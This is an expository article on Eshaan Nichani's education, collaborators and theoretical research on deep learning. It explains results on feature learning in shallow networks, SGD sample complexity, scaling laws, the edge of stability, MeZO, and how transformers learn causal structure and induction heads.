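# Eshaan Nichani: Career and Research in Deep Learning Theory, from MIT to Princeton

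## Education, MIT research, Princeton doctorate and collaborators

Eshaan Nichani is a researcher in the theory of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Engineers improve these networks largely by trial and error, while theorists try to prove why training works, how much data it needs and what the network learns. Nichani began with networks simple enough to analyze exactly and has increasingly worked on transformers, the design behind current language models.

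In early 2026 Nichani was a final-year doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University, according to talk announcements from UT Austin (*Foundations of language models*) and UW–Madison (*ECE RISE-AI Seminar Series*, for February 24). The latest dated evidence is *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which still listed Nichani, one of its five authors, at Princeton on August 19, 2026.

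Nichani earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at MIT, then a Master of Engineering in electrical engineering and computer science, according to Stanford Data Science's profile *Eshaan Nichani*. Caroline Uhler supervised the master's thesis, dated June 2021, and had earlier supervised Nichani's 2019–2020 project in SuperUROP, an MIT program for undergraduate research. Jason D. Lee and Yuxin Chen jointly advised Nichani's doctorate at Princeton. Lee has since moved from Princeton to the University of California, Berkeley, as an associate professor, so the 2026 papers list Lee and Nichani at different universities. Nichani has also interned at the Flatiron Institute's Center for Computational Mathematics in New York. Fellowships from IBM and the US Department of Defense (the NDSEG) supported the doctoral work, and Nichani was named a Rising Star in Data Science in 2025.

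### Gradient descent, sample complexity and transformers

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent. A loss function L measures the network's error on the training examples, and its gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. Each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. The sample complexity of a method is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given accuracy, usually as a function of d, the dimension of the input. When d is 1,000, a method that needs about d² examples needs about a million, compared with about a thousand for a method that needs about d.

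A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each by a vector. Real language models stack many pairs of attention and MLP layers, but Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, study a very small transformer with one pair. The attention layer carries information between positions. It uses a learned matrix to score every position from the vector there and the vector at the last position, applies a softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of all the vectors to the last one. The MLP layer then works on one position at a time. It multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function (here, squaring) to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix.

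### Research at MIT

Nichani's SuperUROP project started from a question about networks with more weights than training examples. Infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them should be useless on new data, so why does gradient descent tend to find a good one? Researchers call this tendency implicit regularization. In the abstract on MIT SuperUROP's profile *Eshaan Nichani*, he proposed to study it in linear autoencoders, which are networks without nonlinear steps that learn to reproduce their input.

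A linear network with L layers computes W_L⋯W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the interesting question is how the separate factors change during training. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the diagonal matrix Σ stretches each by its singular value, and the columns of U are the resulting output directions. Two adjacent layers are aligned when the output directions of the lower one match the input directions of the upper one, which for the first two layers means V₂ = U₁. If every adjacent pair is aligned, the inner factors cancel and the network reduces to U_L(Σ_L⋯Σ₁)V₁ᵀ. If training preserves this alignment, a hard problem about interacting matrices becomes a set of separate problems about products of single numbers.

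Whether training keeps the layers aligned depends on the data. Suppose the loss is the squared error, the columns of X are the inputs, the columns of Y are the targets, and W is the product of all the layers. Every layer's gradient then depends on the error only through the matrix R = (WX − Y)Xᵀ. In an aligned network, a step of gradient descent changes only the layers' singular values if U_LᵀRV₁ is diagonal. For that to hold throughout training, the same directions must in general diagonalize both XXᵀ, the correlations among the inputs, and YXᵀ, the correlations between targets and inputs. An autoencoder can easily meet this condition because its targets are its inputs, which makes the two matrices equal. Alignment also lasts in a network with a single output number if every layer starts with rank one and aligned, because the gradient then rotates only the input direction of the bottom layer.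 With several outputs and arbitrary data, however, the two correlation matrices have no directions in common, and the first step already breaks the alignment.

In 2020 Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Nichani, Daniel Irving Bernstein and Uhler wrote *Balancedness and Alignment are Unlikely in Linear Neural Networks*, whose title gives their general conclusion. Balancedness is usually defined as a stricter condition than alignment, in which adjacent layers also share their singular values. A theory of training that assumes alignment therefore applies to special datasets and starting points, and explains little about the ordinary case.

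According to the same undergraduate abstract, convolutional networks, the standard design for images, seem to need depth to perform well. Radhakrishnan, Nichani and Uhler took this up later in 2020 in *Do Deeper Convolutional Networks Perform Better?*, and it became the subject of Nichani's master's thesis. The question builds on double descent, a finding about network width. As a network widens, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as classical statistics predicts, until the network can fit every training example exactly. Widening it further lowers the error again. In *An Empirical and Theoretical Analysis of the Role of Depth*, Nichani (2021) found that as layers are added, test error falls up to a critical depth and then rises with each further layer, without the second drop seen with width.

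The experiments used two collections of small images, CIFAR10 and ImageNet32. They tested fully convolutional networks, ResNets (which have shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers), and the convolutional neural tangent kernel (CNTK). In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, a network is so wide that its weights barely move, and training amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features. The CNTK is the convolutional case of this limit. Its error also rose with depth, even though a kernel method solves a linear problem and so avoids the difficulty of training very deep networks. This is evidence that the right-hand side of the U is not just a result of gradient descent getting stuck.

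For the theoretical half of the thesis, Nichani simplified further, to convolutional networks that are both linear and infinitely wide. The fixed features of these networks can be written explicitly at any depth, which makes it possible to find the depth that minimizes each of the two parts of the excess error. These are the bias, which comes from what the model cannot represent or is slow to learn, and the variance, which comes from chance variation in the training sample. The claim that more depth can be worse applies only to convolutional networks that fit their training data exactly, so it does not cover a model whose training set is too large for that.

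One other paper from the MIT group appeared in 2022, after the thesis. In it, Nichani and coauthors Chandler Squires, Annie Yun, Raj Agrawal and Uhler studied how to recover cause-and-effect relations between clusters of variables when hidden factors link the variables within each cluster.

### Princeton and the sandbox approach

Nichani's first paper with Lee, written with Yu Bai in 2022, has "escape the NTK regime" in its title. In that regime, a network's features stay as they were at random initialization. The paper began a series on feature learning, in which a network's inner layers learn to compute quantities useful for the task. By 2024 Nichani was asking similar questions about transformers, first about how they learn the causal structure of a sequence and then about how they store facts.

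In a talk at UT Austin, Nichani explains these choices. Reasoning directly about a modern language model is often intractable, so Nichani instead formalizes one observed behavior of such models as a minimal "sandbox" task and proves an end-to-end learning guarantee for it. Nichani argues that this shows how the architecture, the optimization algorithm and the data distribution jointly produce the behavior. The abstract includes two groups of examples. The first concerns neural scaling laws, the regular way in which error falls as models and datasets grow, which Nichani derives from the dynamics of SGD in shallow networks. The second concerns the conditions under which transformers learn to reason in several steps or to solve a new task from examples in the prompt.

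An end-to-end proof must show that gradient descent, from an uninformative start and with a limited number of examples, arrives at weights that solve the task. This is much harder than showing that such weights exist, which is often fairly easy but leaves open whether training a real network would ever produce them.

The paper on in-context factual recall by Huang and colleagues is a good example of the method and also shows its drawbacks. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", a language model has to work out that the relation is nationality and then retrieve Curie's from memory. The simplified version keeps only a list of subjects, a list of answers, a set of relations that match them one to one, and prompts with two solved examples and a query. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning brings a one-layer transformer to at least 99% accuracy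 on this task, with a number of examples that grows only polylogarithmically in the number of stored facts.

To prove their result, Huang and colleagues simplify the problem considerably. They build the MLP layer by hand with the facts already in it and train only the part of attention that depends on position. They also supply the name of the relation as an intermediate answer during training, and show that without it the partly trained model cannot exceed an accuracy of one third. Their guarantee is end-to-end for the fine-tuning stage, but it assumes the model has already learned the facts. In experiments, the model arrived at the same kind of solution when they trained the MLP layer instead of building it, or trained all of attention. Most work of this kind follows the same pattern, with a theorem about a simplified case followed by simulations that restore some of the complications.

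### MeZO

The most applied paper on Nichani's list is *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), by Sadhika Malladi, Tianyu Gao, Nichani, Damian, Lee, Danqi Chen and Sanjeev Arora. It introduced MeZO, a method that trains a full-sized language model without a backward pass. Normal training runs the network forward to get the loss and then backward to get the gradient, and the backward pass takes a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of every layer. MeZO instead estimates the gradient from two forward passes. It draws a random direction z with one entry per weight, measures the loss at w + εz and w − εz for some small ε, and divides the difference by 2ε to get the slope of the loss along z. Multiplying that slope by z gives an estimate of the whole gradient that is very noisy on any one draw but correct on average, because the products of different entries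 of z average to zero. There is no need to store z, since a random number generator restarted from the same seed will reproduce it, so training needs little more memory than running the model. The noise does harm only in directions where the loss curves. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, the slowdown relative to ordinary gradient descent depends on the trace of H divided by its largest eigenvalue, which is roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature. In a pretrained model that number can be far smaller than the number of weights, so the slowdown can be much less than worst-case bounds suggest, since those deteriorate in proportion to the number of weights.

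### Collaborators

Lee has coauthored nearly all of Nichani's papers since 2022. The next most frequent collaborator is Alex Damian, with six joint papers listed on ML Anthology's page *Nichani, Eshaan*. He and Nichani mostly study the behavior of gradient descent. The earliest of the six, *Self-Stabilization* (2023), is about the "edge of stability". On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so training should diverge once λ exceeds 2/η, but real networks hover around that limit and keep improving. The two also collaborated on feature learning in three-layer networks, the causal structure paper and MeZO.

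Rong Ge, of Duke University, joined Damian, Nichani and Lee on a 2023 paper about how smoothing the loss reduces the number of samples SGD needs. Ge's second paper with Nichani is on in-context factual recall, and its first author, Ruomin Huang, is also at Duke.

Nichani is connected to the Flatiron Institute through his work with Alberto Bietti and Denny Wu. Bietti had been writing since 2023 about transformer weight matrices as associative memories, which retrieve a stored item when given its key. The 2024 paper on factual recall by Nichani, Lee and Bietti develops that idea. Wu, who is also at New York University, worked with Nichani on scaling laws for shallow networks. Bietti, Wu and Damian coauthored a 2025 paper with Nichani on how transformers learn compositional functions when the training data progress from easy to hard. Bietti and Wu also coauthored *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral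 Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026), which compares how many facts different training algorithms can store in a single step. Juno Kim of Berkeley and Nichani contributed equally to that paper.

Kim and Nichani also co-wrote the August 2026 paper on linear memories, in which Barnfield and colleagues determine how large a d × d matrix must be to store n associations so that each key retrieves exactly its own partner. In an earlier version, they had proved upper and lower bounds that did not meet and conjectured that the threshold was d² = 2n log n. They then revised the arguments repeatedly with ChatGPT 5.5 and 5.6 until both bounds reached the constant 2. They write that they formulated the problem and supplied the central ideas, while the AI tools helped refine the construction that attains the threshold and assisted "substantially" with the technical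 arguments showing that no linear memory can do better. They call this "an encouraging example of how human–AI collaboration can contribute to mathematical research", and state that they verified all the results and take full responsibility for them.

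## How shallow networks learn features

### Leaving the NTK regime

The linear model of the NTK regime is a first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its starting weights. In this regime, the network computes roughly φ(x)·W, where φ(x) is the gradient of its output with respect to its weights at initialization, and W is the change in the weights since then. Theorists can prove that gradient descent fits the training data with such a model, but the data cannot change φ.

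For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Ghorbani and colleagues proved that kernel methods of this kind need about d^k examples to learn any polynomial of degree k. (Sample counts in this section leave out constants and logarithms.) The bound holds even for (β·x)^k, which depends on a single unknown direction β. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, the kernel needs about a billion examples, even though β has only a thousand coordinates. A network that found β first would then only need to learn a function of one variable. Real networks often outperform their own NTKs, so theorists had to explain how training outside the NTK regime helps.

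*Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (Nichani, Bai and Lee, 2022) proves that a two-layer network can learn certain polynomials from fewer examples than the NTK needs. Each target is an arbitrary polynomial of degree k plus a few terms of the form (β·x)^(k+1). With input dimension d, the NTK needs about d^(k+1) examples, while the network can learn the target from about d^k. The linear term of the network's Taylor expansion around its initial weights fits the degree-k polynomial, and the quadratic term fits the rest. For the quadratic term to matter, the neurons have to move much further than the NTK regime permits, which would normally ruin the linear fit. But the quadratic term depends on the square of each neuron's movement, so giving the movements random signs leaves it unchanged while making the unwanted linear effects nearly cancel. A penalty on the weights steers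 gradient descent toward such solutions. In a simulation with d = 100 and 1,000 examples, test error stayed near 0.6 when the penalty was weak or absent and fell to about 0.2 when it was strong. The penalty is artificial, but in a separate experiment plain gradient descent on a standard network also learned a target of this type, a dense quadratic plus a sparse cubic, from about d² examples. The weights still stay close enough to their starting point for a Taylor expansion to hold, and the paper leaves open how this relates to feature learning.

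### Three-layer networks

A year later, Nichani, Damian and Lee proved in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that gradient descent can train a middle layer to compute a new nonlinear feature. The target function has the form g(f(x)), where f is the hidden feature and g is a function of one variable. In the main example, f is the quadratic xᵀAx for an unknown matrix A, and the inputs again lie on a sphere.

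The algorithm trains the network one layer at a time, keeping the first layer's random weights fixed. It updates the middle layer with a single large gradient step. It then draws new random biases and trains only the output layer, using a second set of examples.

That single step is enough to recover f. The network's output is zero at the start, so its error on each example is simply the target value. The step therefore sets every middle neuron's weights to the same vector, up to sign: the average over the training examples of the target value times the first layer's outputs. On a new input x′, every neuron then receives, again up to sign, a multiple of

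φ(x′) = average over x of g(f(x)) · K(x, x′),

where K(x, x′) measures how similarly the random first layer responds to x and x′. (This φ is a single number, unlike the long vector of NTK features.)

Averaging against K acts as a filter that shrinks the degree-j part of the target by a factor of about d^j, so the lowest-degree part dominates the output. The target g(xᵀAx) has no linear part because it takes the same value at x and −x, and preprocessing removes its mean, so the lowest-degree part left is quadratic. The proof has to show that this quadratic is close to a multiple of xᵀAx. If A spreads its weight over many directions, then in high dimensions xᵀAx behaves like a Gaussian variable, almost independent of any other quadratic xᵀBx that is uncorrelated with it. Since the target depends only on xᵀAx, it has almost no correlation with those other quadratics. The filter therefore outputs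 xᵀAx times the average slope of g, plus a small error, and the output layer only has to fit g, a function of one variable. The argument fails if the average slope is zero.

When g is a polynomial of degree p, kernel methods need about d^(2p) examples because they must learn the highest-degree part of the target. The three-layer network uses only the lowest-degree part to find the feature, so the number of examples it needs does not grow with p. The original bound was d⁴, and an April 2025 revision lowered it to d² for first-layer activations with no constant or linear part. With d = 100 and p = 3, the d² bound gives ten thousand examples for the network, compared with a trillion for kernel methods.

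Existing guarantees for two-layer networks did not cover such targets because they assumed the target depends on only a few directions in the input. This gap could have been a weakness of the proofs, so Nichani and colleagues also constructed a target that two-layer networks cannot learn efficiently. One version of it is zero unless more than half of the input's squared length lies in a particular d/2-dimensional subspace, and grows in proportion to the excess. For a two-layer network to approximate it well, either its width or at least one of its weights must grow faster than any power of d. Gradient descent with a stable step size would need a number of steps that also grows faster than any power of d to produce such a weight. The three-layer network learns the same target from a number of examples polynomial in d.

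The paper trains the network one layer at a time, although real networks aren't trained this way. The paper justifies this by saying that the procedure is already enough to separate three-layer networks from two-layer ones, and that analyzing the first two layers training together would be "incredibly challenging". One workable training method is enough to prove that the deeper network can learn the target, but this proof doesn't show which features ordinary training would find.

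### Hierarchical polynomials

*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) extended the result from quadratics to inner polynomials of any fixed degree k. If the outer polynomial has degree q, the whole target has degree kq and a kernel needs about d^(kq) examples. The three-layer network needs about d^k, roughly what it would take to learn the inner polynomial if the training data included its values. For quadratics this gives d², which no method can beat, since the unknown matrix has about d²/2 entries. The paper reached d² by running the feature-learning stage for many gradient steps instead of one, and did so before the revision of the earlier paper also reached d².

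The inner polynomial must be a sum of many small pieces that depend on separate directions, such as x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆ + … for k = 3. Because there are many independent pieces, their sum is again close to Gaussian, which the filtering argument requires.

The inputs must also be Gaussian, which real data are not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their result with earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which allowed more general inputs but either treated the composite part of the target as a small correction added to the feature or left an error that does not vanish. The Gaussian assumption lets Wang and colleagues prove that the network learns a target that is composite throughout.

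Real tasks presumably involve more than one feature. Fu, Nichani and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks*, consider a polynomial of r different quadratics, with r much smaller than d. With the earlier method, if the target has a substantial linear part in the features, that one combination dominates the first gradient step and every neuron learns it. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the linear part is almost absent, as in a sum of squared features, and start the middle neurons from small random weights so that they spread out over all r features. The network can then recover all the features from about d⁴ examples. Fitting the outer polynomial takes additional examples, but their number depends only on r and the degree, not on d. The same is true of any new polynomial of the same features, which gives a simple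 model of why a pretrained network can learn a related task from little data.

### Single-index models and the information exponent

The three-layer proofs assume that training takes one or more large steps over a whole dataset. Online SGD, which uses each example only once, is closer to how people train large models. Its difficulties already appear with a simpler target, the single-index model σ(w*·x), which has one unknown direction w*. In *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023), Damian, Nichani and colleagues asked how many examples SGD needs to find w* when the inputs are Gaussian and σ is known.

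The answer depends on the information exponent of σ. Any reasonable σ(z) is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero that has a nonzero weight in this sum. It is 1 for the ReLU function max(0, z), 2 for |z| and 3 for z³ − 3z.

When k is large, the loss is very flat at the start of training. Let α = w·w* be the overlap between the current guess and the true direction, both of length one. While α is small, the expected loss is about 1 − cα^k for some constant c, so the useful part of the gradient is proportional to α^(k−1). A random guess in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, α starts near 0.03 and the useful part of the gradient is about 0.00003, while the gradient from one random example has a length of about √d, or 32. Balancing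 signal against noise lets α grow by about α^(2k−3)/d per example, so escaping the flat region takes about d^(k−1) examples. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath had proved in 2021 that online SGD needs this many, but the known lower bound for a broad class of gradient methods was only d^(k/2).

Damian and colleagues closed the gap by changing the loss surface. Their algorithm replaces the loss at w with the average loss over points some distance from w in random perpendicular directions, rescaled to length one. Before rescaling, the distance can be up to d^(1/4) times the length of w. Averaging turns α^k into a sum that also contains lower powers of α, because even powers of the random displacement do not cancel. The surface near the starting point becomes less flat relative to its height, and the noise shrinks faster than the signal. For k = 4, the ratio of squared signal to squared noise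 at the start rises from about d⁻⁴ to d⁻³. Averaging no longer helps once α passes d^(−1/4), but by then plain SGD is fast enough.

Smoothed SGD needs about d^(k/2) examples in total. For d = 1,000 and k = 4, that is about d², or a million, while plain online SGD needs about d³, or a billion. In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and d from 256 to 8,192, the number of examples needed grew at close to the predicted rate. Ordinary training does not smooth the loss explicitly, but the noise in minibatch SGD has a similar averaging effect. Damian and colleagues conjecture that minibatch SGD with a well-chosen step size and batch size would reach the same rate without explicit smoothing.

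The d^(k/2) limit applies only to algorithms that use the labels linearly, through averages of y·h(x) for some function h. The gradient of the squared loss on a fresh example has this form. When the algorithm reuses an example, the weights already depend on y, so the new gradient includes terms in y², which can lower the exponent. For example, if y = z³ − 3z, where z = w*·x, then k = 3, but y² is correlated with z² − 1, so the squared label has exponent 2. Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that reusing data would bring gradient descent down to d^(k/2). Fu and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Yatin Dandi and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, that get past this limit by reusing samples. Lee's paper, written with Kazusato Oko, Taiji Suzuki and Denny Wu, comes close to the information-theoretic limit of about d for polynomial targets. Changing the loss can also get past the d^(k/2)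 limit. The gradient of the absolute error, for example, depends on y only through the sign of the error, which is not linear in y.

### From abrupt learning to smooth scaling laws

On a single-index task, the loss stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly. In large models, the overall loss falls smoothly as a power of data and compute. One proposed explanation is that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at its own time, and that the many sudden drops add up to a smooth curve. Earlier versions of this explanation assumed that the skills do not interfere with one another. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) instead derived the explanation from the training of an actual network.

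Their target is a sum of P single-index tasks,

a₁σ(v₁·x) + a₂σ(v₂·x) + … + a_Pσ(v_P·x),

with perpendicular directions v_p, an even σ whose information exponent is above 2, and weights a_p proportional to p^(−β). The learner is a two-layer network, and online SGD trains both layers at once, so the objection to layerwise training does not apply here. One simplification remains: the output weight of each neuron equals the squared length of its input weights.

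Take one task with weight a and σ equal to the fourth Hermite polynomial. In the limit of small steps, the squared overlap s between a neuron and its direction grows at rate 8as², which gives

s(t) = 1/(1/s₀ − 8at).

This expression blows up at time T = 1/(8as₀). Halfway to T the squared overlap has only doubled, and at 90% of T it has grown tenfold, which from a start of 1/1,000 is still just 1%. Almost all of the learning happens in the last moments before T. (The formula stops being accurate once s is no longer small, and s then levels off near 1.)

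Once a neuron has learned its task, that task disappears from the remaining error and no longer attracts other neurons. Before that, the neurons are so small that they barely affect one another. Most of the proof shows that these two facts keep the tasks nearly separate throughout training. Previous guarantees for ordinary networks had a complexity exponential in the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which ruled out a power law over many tasks. Ren and colleagues make this dependence polynomial.

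The scaling law then follows from adding up the loss on the tasks not yet learned. The time to learn task p is proportional to 1/a_p, and so to p^β. After the first p tasks, the remaining loss is the sum of q^(−2β) over all later tasks q, which is about p^(1−2β)/(2β − 1) when β is above 1/2. The number of tasks learned by time t grows as t^(1/β), so the loss falls as t^((1−2β)/β). A network with m neurons can learn only about m tasks, so its loss levels off at about m^(1−2β). If compute is width times training steps, using the best width for each compute budget makes the loss fall as compute to the power (1 − 2β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.8 that power is −1/3, so eight times the compute halves the loss.

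Ren and colleagues simulated networks of different widths with d = 2,048, P = 1,024 and β = 0.8. As predicted, the summed curves followed a smooth power law and then flattened. The best loss at each compute budget fell slightly faster than compute to the −1/3 power, a difference they attribute to the finite number of tasks. The simulations used gradient descent on the exact expected loss, so they test how the steps add up but not the effect of sampling noise. They included half as many tasks as dimensions, while the theorem covers only up to some small power of d, so the behavior seems to extend beyond the proof.

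The inputs are still Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose studying unequal variances next, which would add a second exponent to the law. They also assume that the weights a_p follow a power law, so their result explains how a power law in the importance of skills leads to one in the loss, but not why real skills would have that distribution.

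### The edge of stability

All of these SGD proofs use small steps, whereas real networks often train at the edge of stability. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain why full-batch gradient descent does not diverge there. In one of their runs, with a step size η of 0.02, the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss in any direction) rose for about 2,200 steps until it reached 2/η = 100, then hovered there. Just above that value, the weights begin to bounce along the sharpest direction with an amplitude x that grows at every step, as it would if the loss were quadratic. But the loss also has a third-order term, which adds x²/2 times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss, so each step also pushes the weights toward flatter regions. Once x is large enough, this push outweighs the tendency of the sharpness to rise. The sharpness drops below 2/η,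 the bouncing dies down, and the cycle can start again. Over longer periods, gradient descent therefore behaves as if it were minimizing the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The argument does not need Gaussian inputs, and its predictions closely matched the training of small fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 CIFAR10 images and of a two-layer transformer on movie-review sentences. It does assume that only one direction is unstable at a time, and the motion looks much more chaotic when there are several. The paper also assumes the initial rise in sharpness and leaves its cause as an open question.

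## How transformers learn causal structure and multi-step tasks

Text is ordered, unlike the inputs in Nichani's work on shallow networks, and a transformer has to learn which earlier tokens each token depends on. One circuit that does this is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "A B … A", it predicts B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued from experiments in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these circuits play a major role in in-context learning, in large models as well as small ones. That left open why gradient descent would build such a circuit. Nichani, Damian and Lee proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) that gradient descent on a simplified transformer learns which positions in a sequence depend on which, and that it builds an induction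 head as a special case.

### The task and the model

Each sequence in the task has T tokens from an alphabet of S symbols. A hidden graph, the same for every sequence, gives each position at most one parent among the earlier positions. Each sequence also has its own random transition rule π, where π(s′|s) is the probability that a position holds s′ if its parent holds s. Symbols at root positions, which have no parent, are drawn from the rule's long-run distribution μ. The last token is instead uniformly random, and the model has to predict the symbol that would follow it under π. Since the graph never changes, the model can store it in its weights, but it has to infer the rule from the context.

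If each position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence is a Markov chain. If each even position's parent is the odd position just before it, the sequence is a list of pairs, like a prompt of worked examples.

The transformer has two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each layer appends its output to the token's vector instead of adding it, which keeps different information separate. Nichani and colleagues prove that any attention-only transformer can be rewritten in this form. When they trained the full model, all but three weight blocks stayed small. For the theorem, they set the small weights to zero, fix the output block, and train only the two blocks that control attention. In the first layer, a T × T matrix holds a score for how much position i attends to position j, regardless of the tokens. In the second, an S × S matrix compares tokens. This second matrix starts as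 a small multiple β of the identity. The last position therefore initially gives position i a weight proportional to exp(β·m), where m is the share of i's first-layer attention that falls on tokens equal to the last token. The prediction is the weighted average of the tokens.

These two matrices are enough to solve the task. If the first layer makes every position attend only to its parent, m is 1 when the parent matches the last token and 0 otherwise (apart from the roots). With a large β, the second layer then averages the tokens whose parents match. For example, if the last token is A and five earlier positions have A as their parent, three holding B and two holding C, the model predicts B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, which are their frequencies among those five positions.

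Training starts with the first matrix at zero, so each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. Gradient descent trains only the first matrix, then only the second. Training uses the exact expected loss, as if data were unlimited, so the theorem gives no sample complexity.

### Why the gradient finds the graph

Suppose position i attends slightly more to position j. The second layer will then give i more weight whenever the token at j matches the last token. This improves the prediction if the token at i is a likely child of the token at j. Since β is small at first, the benefit is proportional to

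g(i, j) = E[π(sᵢ|sⱼ)/μ(sᵢ)] − 1,

up to an error that shrinks for long sequences. The average is over both rules and sequences. The ratio measures how much more likely than usual sᵢ would be if sⱼ were its parent.

When j is the parent of i, g(i, j) is the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens. This is the average of P(s, s′)/(P(s)P(s′)) over the pairs that occur, minus 1, and it is zero if the tokens are independent. For any other earlier position j, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds g(i, j) by the average of the information sᵢ shares with its parent and the information it shares with sⱼ. Given the rule, sⱼ can be related to sᵢ only through the parent. By the data processing inequality, sⱼ therefore shares no more information with sᵢ than the parent does, so the parent's entry is the largest.

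A simple example, not taken from the paper, is a two-state Markov chain that flips with probability 0.1, so that μ is 1/2 for each state. A token equals its parent with probability 0.9, in which case the ratio is 1.8. Otherwise it is 0.2. The average ratio is 1.64, and subtracting 1 gives a mutual information of 0.64 with the parent. Over two steps the chain changes state with probability 0.18, which gives a mutual information of about 0.41 with the grandparent. The gradient still uses the one-step ratios, however, so the grandparent's entry is instead 0.82 × 1.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.512. This is just under the Cauchy–Schwarz bound of 0.525 and well below the parent's 0.64.

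Training would still go wrong if every sequence came from this one chain. Position i can also attend to itself, and its own entry would be 0.8, higher than the parent's, because symbols usually repeat under this rule. The paper excludes this case by assuming that the rules average out to uniform probabilities. For example, if half the sequences flip with probability 0.1 and half with 0.9, the parent's entry is still 0.64, but the entries for the position itself and the grandparent average to zero.

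Gradient descent therefore raises the parent's score fastest, and its lead grows until nearly all the attention is on the parent, with at most about 1/T elsewhere. For a root, all the earlier entries are zero and attention stays nearly even. The procedure resembles the Chow–Liu algorithm of 1968, which reconstructs a tree from the mutual information between pairs of variables. The transformer is trained only to predict the next token, without that algorithm being programmed into it.

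In the second stage, β grows to about the logarithm of the effective sequence length, which is T divided by the largest number of leaves on any tree in the graph. The final loss exceeds the minimum by at most about log T divided by a small power of that length. For a Markov chain, the effective length is T. If one position is the parent of all the others, the effective length is close to 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee, because the context contains only examples of what follows a single symbol. The trained model also works on new rules unlike those in training, as long as they give no transition a probability too close to zero.

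In a Markov chain, each position's parent is the position before it, so the first layer learns to copy the previous token. The second layer finds the positions whose copied token matches the last token in the sequence and averages the tokens at those positions. This is an induction head, except that it uses every earlier occurrence instead of just the latest. With the same training on the list of pairs, the first layer learns to link each answer to its question.

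### Experiments

Nichani and colleagues also trained the full two-layer model without fixing any weights. With ten symbols and 20 positions, its first layer came to match the hidden graph, whether that graph was a Markov chain, a list of pairs or a random graph. On 20 random graphs with three symbols, positions with a parent put an average of 0.837 of their attention on that parent, with a standard deviation of 0.054. A more standard transformer, with random embeddings and MLP layers, showed about the same pattern, although on the random graph the positions without a parent oddly attended to the first token. The result therefore does not seem to depend on training the layers separately.

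When each position has k parents, one head cannot copy them all separately. Nichani and colleagues construct a solution with k heads in the first layer, each copying one parent, and a second layer that attends to positions where all k match. Trained models learned this solution on three graphs. In two of them, the parents were the previous two or three tokens, and in the third they were position i − 1 and a position about halfway back to the start. The heads needed small random starting weights, since identical heads would receive identical gradients. The paper does not prove that gradient descent separates them.

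### Parallel and later work on induction heads

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied the Markov chain case at the same time in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Their transformers first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the frequency of each symbol in the context, and then switched abruptly to the frequencies of pairs. The intermediate solution seemed to delay the final one, since training was faster on data that made single-symbol frequencies useless. Nichani's simplified model starts close to the intermediate solution because its second layer averages all the tokens almost evenly. His theorem therefore covers only the last transition. The theory of Edelman and colleagues is narrower, covering two gradient steps on a linear model of two-state chains. They also noticed that the first layer goes through a phase in which it looks back an odd number of tokens.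 The formula for g gives the same pattern when two-state rules average to uniform, because the grandparent's entry cancels while the great-grandparent's remains.

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, extend the training theory to tokens that depend on several predecessors at fixed distances. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, treat general graphs with several parents. They note that if every head maximizes ordinary mutual information, the heads can all learn the same parent. They therefore tie each head to a different parent–child relationship and prove that gradient ascent then recovers the whole graph. But their training objective is designed to find the graph, so the result doesn't answer Nichani's question about ordinary next-token training with several heads.

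Several heads may not be necessary. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer with one head per layer that handles Markov chains of any order. Its training proof covers only first-order chains, but the transformer it analyzes has more standard components than Nichani's, including MLP and normalization layers.

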